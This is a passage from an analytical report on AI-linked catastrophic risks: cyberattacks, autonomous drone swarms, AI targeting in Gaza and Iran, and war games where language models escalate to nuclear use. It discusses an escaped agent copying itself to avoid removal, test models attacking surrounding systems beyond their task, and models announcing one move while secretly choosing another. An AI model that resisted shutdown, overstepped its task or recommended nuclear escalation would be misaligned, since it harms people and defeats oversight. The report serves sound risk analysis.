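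Dubber and Lazar's third premise is that copying would make an escaped agent almost impossible to remove. They imagine a network of copies, with parts of the model stored on many machines, that could repair itself whenever defenders found a copy. The argument depends most on this premise, because without it the owner could switch the agent off. It is also the weakest premise at present. NotPetya was tiny and ran on ordinary office computers, while a capable AI model needs a lot of memory and specialised chips, and becomes slow if its parts are far apart.

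Dubber and Lazar accept that these limits are real but call them engineering hurdles that they expect well-resourced states to overcome within a few years. They note that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without anyone noticing in time. But a thief only has to copy the data once, while an agent needs expensive computing power for as long as it runs, and whoever pays for that power has a reason to find out what is using it. Smaller models with the same skills would weaken this objection, so the premise could become true without any breakthrough.

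The evidence that agents exceed their instructions is better. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried in none. But trying to leave a test environment is much easier than surviving outside it while people search for the agent.

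The last premise is that the damage would be catastrophic. Dubber and Lazar use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophe as an event with enormous losses, often largely non-monetary. Posner puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near the bottom of the scale. The only damage figure Dubber and Lazar give for a past cyberattack is in dollars, and they don't explain how the losses would lead to a comparable number of deaths.

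### Deaths rather than money

Past attacks on infrastructure have killed very few people. After the Russian unit's 2015 attack in Ukraine, engineers restored power within hours by operating the switches by hand at the substations. WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later concluded that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death.

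The winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021 gives some idea of what a longer blackout might do. It left more than four million homes without power, some for days, and state officials counted 246 deaths from the storm as a whole. The tsunami killed roughly 900 times as many people.

Deaths would rise faster as a blackout went on. Most hospitals can get through the first day on generators, but after a week or two they may be out of fuel, and the water pumps may have stopped as well. To kill on the scale of the tsunami, a cyberattack would probably have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, in so many places at once that no region could help another. Extreme weather or a war would make the effects worse. An attack on a nuclear command system could kill far more people through the response it provoked.

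AI could help most with attacking many organisations at once, because agents can work in parallel. It helps less with destroying equipment, because power stations and waterworks differ, and an agent that knows one may not understand another. The best result AISI reported in May on "Cooling Tower", a simulation of a single plant, was 3 successes in 10 attempts.

The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Losses in the tens of billions seem quite likely at some point, given the damage two simple programs did in 2017. Hundreds of thousands of deaths from a cyberattack alone seem unlikely without some further step that nobody has yet demonstrated. Cyberattacks may be more dangerous as a risk factor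 that makes another catastrophe worse, for example by disabling hospitals during a pandemic.

Dubber and Lazar's advice is sound even if their scenario is wrong. They recommend that operators keep manual controls and paper records, and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. Ukraine's engineers could restore power quickly because their equipment still had manual switches.

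### Do defenders gain as much?

AI companies often respond to worries about cyberattacks by noting that defenders can use the same models. A defender who finds a flaw can fix it, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. In two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to find and fix real problems in their own research platform, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

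After a defender finds a flaw, the software's maker still has to publish a fix and every user has to install it. Attackers can also learn from the fix where the flaw was. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed ways to exploit the flaws appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

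Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company needs 40 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company still needs 40, it is exposed for 38 days. If the company also becomes 15 times faster, its exposure falls to less than a day. Equal gains in speed would therefore help defenders, but only if they came in the slow part of the work, which is usually testing and installing fixes rather than finding flaws.

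Power companies and hospitals will find it hardest to update their software quickly. Some of their equipment is decades old, and its makers either never intended it to be connected to the internet or no longer supply fixes. Rushing updates is also risky. According to Adevărul, US officials linked the rush to update software to several recent failures, including one that affected American air traffic.

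Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best models, as OpenAI did with Astra. The head start lasts until models that anyone can download catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimates that this takes about four months on short cyber tasks and seven months on its simulated networks, though the second estimate rests on fewer tests. Four months is plenty of time for a software company to fix its product, but it may not be enough for a water company that updates its control systems once a year.

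Defenders currently have one clear advantage, because attackers' AI agents are easy to detect. Google found that the agents leave obvious traces because they trade stealth for speed, and Irregular's evasion results fit with this. An organisation that watches its network and can respond quickly may therefore gain as much from AI as its attackers do. Organisations that don't will probably lose out, and the NCSC's evidence suggests that there are many of them, since AI-assisted attackers still get in through default passwords and badly configured systems.

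## Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

Cyberattacks have killed very few people so far, but armed drones kill people in Ukraine every day. In most of those attacks, a person still chooses the target. If software both chose the targets and flew the drones, a few people might be able to launch an attack that now takes an army. They would still have to build a huge number of drones and get them to their victims.

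### From sensor to strike

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. As the Turkish broadcaster A News explains, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

The weapon goes through four steps. It *senses* its surroundings with a camera, radar or another sensor, and then *classifies* the objects it detects. In a modern drone, software learns to do this from thousands of images of things like rivers, military trucks and people. The software scores how well each object matches a category, and the designers have to set the minimum score for a match. A lower minimum makes the weapon attack more things that aren't targets but miss fewer things that are. The weapon then *selects* one of the matching objects, within any limits its operators have set on area, time or type of target. Finally,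 it *attacks*, usually by steering into the object and exploding.

A weapon can do all this without AI. The US government's definition, in its submissions to the UN, is much the same as the one above, and critics complain that it also covers naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Israel's Harpy, a flying weapon from the late 1980s that hunts for enemy radars, is fairly predictable because it responds to one simple signal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want separate rules for weapons that depend on machine learning, which can fail in less obvious ways. For example, a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and the military using it may not discover this until it is fighting there.

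Most military drones are not autonomous weapons. Many are flown by a remote pilot who makes every decision. Some can find their own way when an enemy jams satellite signals, but attack only what a person has picked. Others can also track a target that a person has marked, such as a tank, and steer themselves into it. One Ukrainian drone of this kind, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, hands control to an onboard computer for the last 500 metres, and dozens of units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

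The difference between tracking a target and selecting one may lie entirely in the software. Some weapons can either wait for a person's approval or attack without it, so even someone who examines the drone may be unable to tell which it did.

### Evidence from recent wars

Ukraine and Russia want autonomous drones mainly because they can keep operating when jamming cuts their radio link. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe writes that nobody has reliable counts of drones with autonomous functions, but that they seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. What the software did varied considerably across the cases she describes.

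| Case | What people chose | What the software reportedly did | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Possibly the targets, in advance | Killed Russian soldiers | The drones may have followed a preset program |
| Russia's V2U drone, from early 2025 | Possibly only when and where to launch it | Selected and attacked targets | Wreckage shows what the drone could do, not what it did |
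| A strike on a tank, November 2025 | The tank | Steered the last stretch after the radio link failed | The tank was only "probably" Russian |
| Russian-occupied Crimea, date unknown | Unclear | Chose targets with no radio link | The claim comes from Ukraine's former defence minister |
| A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station | Chose the exact point to hit | Investigators worked this out from wreckage |

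The Zaporizhzhia attack is the best documented. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* (in Romanian) details the findings of a New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone to the station, but experts and military officials believe that software picked the final target, probably propane tanks. The wreckage of this and other drones contained small Nvidia computers and no antennas. Katerina Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

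The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence of what the software was aiming at. The drone hit a wall, so it may not have been aiming at the people it killed. Ruberry (2026) titled his article *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, while McAuliffe calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. Her description seems more accurate, because people chose the place and the software chose only a target within it.

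The Crimean claim would be a clearer case of autonomy, but nobody has been able to confirm it. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules, which require a person to verify targets in the final stages. Nobody can do that for a drone that has no radio link and chooses its own target. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean the ability to limit a weapon or switch it off, and they don't insist that a person check each target.

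The evidence from earlier wars is no better. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) is more careful than Hendrycks and colleagues about the 2020 drone attack in Libya, and says only that a UN report suggested the drone was acting autonomously. It also mentions a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems capable of engaging targets without an operator, but the count doesn't show how often armies use the autonomous mode.

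Some people who work on these weapons doubt that human operators will disappear soon. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and endanger civilians or its own side.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

A drone swarm is a group of drones that work together towards shared objectives. In May 2021, Israel became the first state to use one in combat, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*.

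Killing many people with guns or tanks takes many soldiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* argues that a weapon of mass destruction removes this limit, because one person can use it to kill a great many people with very little support. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, thinks small autonomous drones that hunt people would be such a weapon. He estimates that they could cost as little as $100 each if mass-produced. If half kill their target and delivery doubles the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. A single nuclear warhead can cost that much, and a state has to spend billions to develop its first.

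Autonomy matters to this argument because pilots are scarce. If each pilot flew one drone at a time, flying 200,000 at once would take 200,000 pilots. Software could replace the pilots, but not the people who build, store, transport and launch the drones. The claim that an attack on this scale would need "very little support" therefore seems too strong, though the attack would still need far fewer people than an army.

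Writing for the Modern War Institute, Zachary Kallenborn argues that drone swarms can exceed any threshold for mass destruction, because the owner can always add more drones. He cites the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later. Those flights show that a computer can coordinate a large group, but nobody was trying to shoot the drones down. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* summarises a later talk in which he compared swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear ones.

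Aguirre and Kallenborn disagree about why drone swarms are dangerous. Kallenborn thinks they couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Aguirre thinks they could be quite selective, and worries that this would make people more willing to use them. A government that would hesitate to gas a city might use drones to kill members of one ethnic group, and it would capture the city's buildings undamaged.

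### Production, delivery and incentives

Maas and colleagues take these arguments seriously but doubt that swarms could cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least one million people across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years.

Maas and colleagues thought industry couldn't make enough drones for a catastrophic attack. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected buyers worldwide to purchase more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone, so they accepted that such an attack might be possible if the whole civilian drone industry switched to making weapons. But they didn't expect anyone to acquire enough autonomous weapons in the next decade or so.

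This premise now looks out of date. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ten million is 5,000 times the number of attack drones that Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Janes was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, and some of Ukraine's drones carry no weapons, but the forecast would still be much too low after adjusting for these differences.

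The exact number is less certain. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million first-person-view drones in 2026, which pilots fly through an onboard camera. He adds that Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones. That would bring the total above 16 million, which doesn't fit Zelensky's figure. Output is clearly growing fast, though. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported in October that, according to the ministry, deliveries to the army in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025.

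Very few of these drones can choose their own targets. The Nvidia computers in the Russian wreckage cost a few hundred dollars each, more than Aguirre assumes for a whole drone. His figure may prove right as chips get cheaper, but today's drones don't support it.

Delivery is still a serious obstacle. Most of Ukraine's small drones have a short range, and crews launch them near the front. An attacker who wanted to kill a million people in several regions of the world would have to move the drones across borders without anyone stopping the shipments. Shrinking the drones wouldn't solve this because Maas and colleagues doubt that very small ones could carry enough power or explosive to do much more than reconnaissance.

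Maas and colleagues also question whether states have much reason to build a vast swarm, since many of those that could afford one already have more destructive weapons. Even North Korea's nuclear warheads cost only an estimated $18 million to $53 million each. They expect armies to add swarms to their existing deterrents rather than replace them. Their argument is convincing for nuclear powers but less so for other states, because making drones requires no uranium and Ukraine has shown that a country without nuclear weapons can build them by the million.

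A terrorist group would find it very hard to build a swarm of this size in secret, but smaller attacks are more plausible. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* cites a Metaculus forecast that gives a 75% chance of autonomous weapons killing more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. It would take about 20,000 attacks of that size to kill a million people.

### How many drones would it take?

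Let *D* be the number of deaths, *h* the share of arriving drones that kill someone, and *l* the share that defences stop on the way. If each drone kills at most one person, the attacker needs

N = D / (h × (1 − l))

Aguirre assumes a 50% success rate, and nobody appears to have published a measured hit rate or loss rate for autonomous drones attacking a city. The table applies his 50% to the drones that arrive, keeps his cost of $200 per drone including delivery, and shows the effect of losing more drones on the way.

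| Share lost to defences | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Drones for 1 million deaths | Cost of 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 2 million | $400 million |
| 50% | 400,000 | 4 million | $800 million |
| 90% | 2 million | 20 million | $4 billion |
| 99% | 20 million | 200 million | $40 billion |

At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine's factories would take about a week to make 200,000, about ten weeks to make 2 million and 20 years to make 200 million. The number of drones needed for an attack depends most on the share lost to defences, and does not depend on the price of each drone. Raising losses from zero to 99% multiplies the number needed by 100, while cutting the hit rate from 50% to 10% multiplies it by five.

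Assuming that defenders intercept a fixed percentage of drones may overstate their success, because they can run out of ammunition. But defenders can use mass production too, and Ukraine's boom in drone production includes interceptors.

The war also suggests that a 50% hit rate is much too high, at least against soldiers. Both sides have deployed millions of drones. If half had killed someone, millions would have died, but published estimates put deaths from all weapons in the hundreds of thousands for both armies combined. The comparison is rough because soldiers take cover and many drones attack vehicles or only watch. A crowd in a city would be more exposed.

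Founders Pledge claims, without giving a source, that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. Similar arithmetic casts doubt on this figure. If ten million drones a year cost even $100 each, that rate would mean a million dead soldiers every year. Perhaps the figure is the cost of a successful strike rather than an average one.

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin says he thinks a catastrophe would require drones that cost less than $1 each and defences that lag behind, conditions that Maas and colleagues discuss. The condition about defences fits the table well. The price condition seems too strict for an attack that kills a million people, since a large military power could afford $40 billion, but it may be reasonable for an attack on a much larger share of humanity.

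A government would lose almost no drones if it used them against its own unarmed citizens. It also wouldn't have to ship the drones abroad, and it could carry out the killing over years. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and mass repression only as cases that need more research, but the argument about manpower seems strongest here. The organisers of the 1994 Rwandan genocide needed a very large number of people to kill at least half a million in about 100 days, mostly with simple weapons. A government with enough autonomous drones might not need so many people. Such a massacre in one country could kill more than a million people and still fall outside Maas and colleagues' definition, which requires several regions.

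Maas and colleagues worry more about AI's effects on nuclear weapons than about autonomous weapons as a possible cause of global catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* likewise advises donors to focus on the chance of war between great powers rather than on "killer robots".

### Could autonomy protect civilians?

There is a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons. A machine doesn't shoot out of panic or revenge, and its owner can risk losing it while it waits for a clearer view. Software may also hit a particular kind of object more accurately than a pilot would. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons that target people, accepts that such weapons could fairly easily be programmed never to attack children or the wounded.

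Robots could also replace soldiers. If half the people who die in wars are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would roughly halve the deaths in each war, and total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes the same civilian share and calculates that robots would increase total casualties only if nations regarded losing soldiers rather than machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. Its author thought total casualties could rise or fall.

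Autonomous weapons are usually said to make war more likely because leaders start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the weapons make offensive war politically easier in this way. The Future of Life Institute also warns of escalation, citing estimates that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people and has a 0.5% to 20% chance of happening in the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the expected death toll would rise by roughly 500,000 to 150 million, while the institute expects the weapons to save the lives of tens of thousands of soldiers at most.

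The war in Ukraine has already killed far more soldiers than that, so at the low end the expected loss is about equal to the number of lives machines might save in one large war. At the high end, the institute's argument still holds by a wide margin. But the increase of a tenth is an assumption, and nobody knows how to measure it.

Accurate targeting software can also kill many civilians where few of the possible targets are military. Suppose a weapon's software recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. If half the trucks on a road are military, about 2% of the trucks it attacks will be civilian. If only one truck in a hundred is military, about two-thirds of those it attacks will be civilian. A weapon that performs well at the front could therefore be far more dangerous to civilians in a city.

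People are harder to classify than trucks. Kallenborn points out that a wounded soldier is usually not a lawful target, but may become one by aiming a weapon. He expects fewer difficulties at sea, where warships look different from civilian ships. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the laws protecting civilians are harder to comply with because these weapons' effects are difficult to predict and limit. It wants binding rules, which governments have so far failed to agree on in Geneva.

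Better aim helps civilians only if the people using the weapon want to spare them. At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a more accurate drone might have hit the propane tanks instead of the wall, putting people there in greater danger. A fair test of the humanitarian case would compare civilian deaths from piloted and autonomous drones in similar attacks. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to do while outsiders can't tell which drones selected their own targets.

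## Targeting, military advice and nuclear command

Armies increasingly use decision-support systems to recommend targets. The systems don't fire weapons themselves, so their influence depends on how carefully people check the recommendations. Similar software could advise leaders in a nuclear crisis, where acting on one bad recommendation could kill millions.

### From sensor data to a recommended target

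A targeting system takes in more data than its users could review, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls, phone locations and lists of known fighters. The software first links records that refer to the same person, vehicle or building. Like the software in an autonomous weapon, it then scores how closely each possible target matches examples that analysts have labelled. It lists those above a minimum score, often in order of importance. Some systems also suggest a weapon and estimate how many civilians are nearby. An analyst reviews the recommendation, and a commander approves or rejects it.

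Errors can enter at any of these steps. A phone may have changed hands since the army linked it to a fighter. A system trained on fighters' calls may flag a rescue worker who talks to the same people. The commander sees only a name and a location, so they cannot spot either mistake. The score can also mislead, because 90 out of 100 may mean only that someone closely resembles the labelled examples, not that there is a 90% chance the person is a fighter.

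The best-known American programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone video. In 2023 the US Defense Department was testing five general-purpose language models for military planning, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

### Short reviews and automation bias

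Human review protects people only if the reviewer can find mistakes and looks for them. A reviewer with only a few seconds can't check the underlying evidence. Even with enough time, a reviewer may not look because of *automation bias*, which is undue trust in a machine's output. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials who come to rely on AI advice will follow it with so little thought that the software is effectively in charge.

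During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers operating the battery had very little time to question that.

Speed also increases the number of mistakes that reviewers have to catch. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations a month and 10 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches eight of them lets two through. If the system then makes 10,000 recommendations a month with the same error rate, 1,000 will be wrong. Reviewers may still approve every target, but if they are so rushed that they catch only one mistake in ten, they will let 900 through.

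Giving reviewers more time would make their checks less rushed but might do little about automation bias. An army could ask analysts for their own judgement before showing them the system's recommendation. It could also add known false targets to the list and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. Without a test like that, an army that says a human approves every strike offers little evidence of how much protection the approval gives.

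### Gaza

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses AI to recommend targets in Gaza. In November 2023 it described a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that quickly recommends targets for analysts to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that an AI system activated in the 2021 war produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army used to produce about 50 a year in Gaza.

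The most serious claims are about another system, Lavender, and come from press interviews. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

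At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% figure is also right, about 3,700 of those people were on the list by mistake. Outsiders can't check either figure without the army's records.

In both accounts, software combines intelligence about individuals and people then make the decisions, but the accounts disagree about how much work those people did. The officers also said that the army accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. People set that limit, and it could have led to many civilian deaths without any AI. If the officers are right, Lavender supplied enough names for the army to apply the limit on a very large scale.

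### The conflicts of 2026

American officials have confirmed only in general terms that they used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces were using AI tools to sort large amounts of data and that humans made the final decisions about what to shoot. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. These reports make it likely that a commercial language model had some role in both operations, but they don't establish what it contributed to any particular strike.

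Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners choose many targets long before a war starts, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each one.

On the same day, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated information about the site. This finding is not evidence that AI chose the school, because outdated information can mislead a human analyst as easily as a machine. But an AI system using the same records would repeat the mistake faster, and a reviewer who checked its recommendations only against those records would approve them.

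### Language models as national leaders

A language model can also advise on whether to threaten or attack another country. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis with different advisers, so they test models in war games.

Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. In each game, one model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Each model played 10 games from each starting point, for a total of 150 games.

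GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.13% to 0.21% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of GPT-4-Base's. Eight nations take hundreds of actions in a game, so even GPT-3.5's 0.21% amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game, although those games had started without any conflict. GPT-4-Base averaged about 20. It wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to explain one attack, after noting that many countries have nuclear weapons.

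All five models are now obsolete, and their results were also easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the version with no initial incident, using the small model Mistral-7B. Turning down the setting that controls how random its answers are cut its average escalation score by 48%. An instruction of under 50 words, asking it to think about de-escalation before acting, cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

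Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model and didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Also, if a 50-word instruction can halve escalation, a differently worded one might increase it just as much, and an officer might write one without meaning to.

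### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer, more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another as leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the other side was about to strike first.

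Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes on military forces. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model went at least this far in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

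| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's lower, though still extreme, choice to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

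GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. A test without a deadline would therefore have made it look much safer. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the deadlines alone caused the change.

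The rules of the game probably account for much of the nuclear use. The side that escalates further on a turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't count towards the result. A model trying to win therefore has good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. This makes the games better evidence that models will use nuclear weapons when rewarded for it than that they would if millions of deaths counted against them. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial and that 21 games were too few to establish every finding firmly.

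### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions rather than whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country the model was advising and the description of the threat produced 9,514 questions. Each model answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

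Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect real policies, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

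Part of the gap between this figure of under 2% and the tactical nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games comes from what each study counted. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest probably comes from the rules and the way each crisis built on earlier moves.

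Models often changed their answer when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asked once would see one recommendation with a fluent explanation, and no sign that asking again might contradict it. Automation bias is especially dangerous here because the officer may trust a judgement that the model doesn't reliably repeat.

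The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent couldn't retaliate. In the scenario where that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt included an instruction to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language, including GPT-5.2, which was restrained in Payne's games without a deadline. Touchent's game made launching a guaranteed and risk-free way to win, so it mostly tested whether a model would hold back for moral reasons that weren't in the prompt.

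### What simulated leaders can show

These experiments provide very little evidence about how presidents and generals behave. Unlike them, a model can't die or lose family in a war it recommends. It has also learned from what people write about war, and Rivera and colleagues suggest that international relations scholars write more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down.

There is little human data to compare with the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues collected none, but they cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Those experts weren't in real danger either. The historical record covers real crises, but it is short. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which could reflect a strong moral rule against it, good deterrence, or luck. Payne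 notes that the rule may be weaker than it looks, because everyone who studies it lives in a world where every crisis since then has ended without nuclear use.

The experiments are more useful as tests of AI advisers. An adviser that changes its recommendation when someone rewords the question, adds a deadline or asks again isn't reliable enough for a crisis, whatever a human leader would have done. But a consistent adviser can still be dangerous. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

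A better experiment would give real officials the same crisis with and without AI advice, and measure whether the advice changed what they did. None of these studies did that. It would also help if people without a commercial interest ran the test, because some members of Jensen's team work for Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the companies building military decision systems for the US government.

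### Six routes to nuclear escalation

A nuclear war could kill far more people than any of the attacks in earlier sections. An American war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. Some climate scientists calculate that even 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas could produce enough smoke to damage harvests around the world and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though others dispute these models. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make such a war more likely. These involve nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use.

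The most direct route to catastrophe is letting a machine order a nuclear launch or choose the targets. A faulty sensor or an unexpected interaction between systems could then start a war before anyone could stop it. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". In a crisis, operators could switch it on to launch missiles if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few people remained involved. Maas and colleagues found little interest among states in full automation, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since promised in some form to keep humans in control. Automation is still tempting because a threat to retaliate may be more believable if no frightened leader can call it off.

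In a second route, people still make the decision but have less time. If AI speeds up a conventional war, leaders may feel they have to act before checking their information. They could launch because of a mistake, which Maas and colleagues call *inadvertent* escalation. A government might also rush because it wrongly believed its rival had a very fast AI system.

AI used outside the nuclear system could also disrupt nuclear command. Command centres need electricity and intelligence from other computers. If an AI managing a power grid or an intelligence database failed during a crisis, a command post might lose contact with its forces or receive false information about what the enemy was doing. Its officers could mistake the failure for the start of an attack. This danger is hard to assess because it depends on connections that even the systems' owners may not have noticed.

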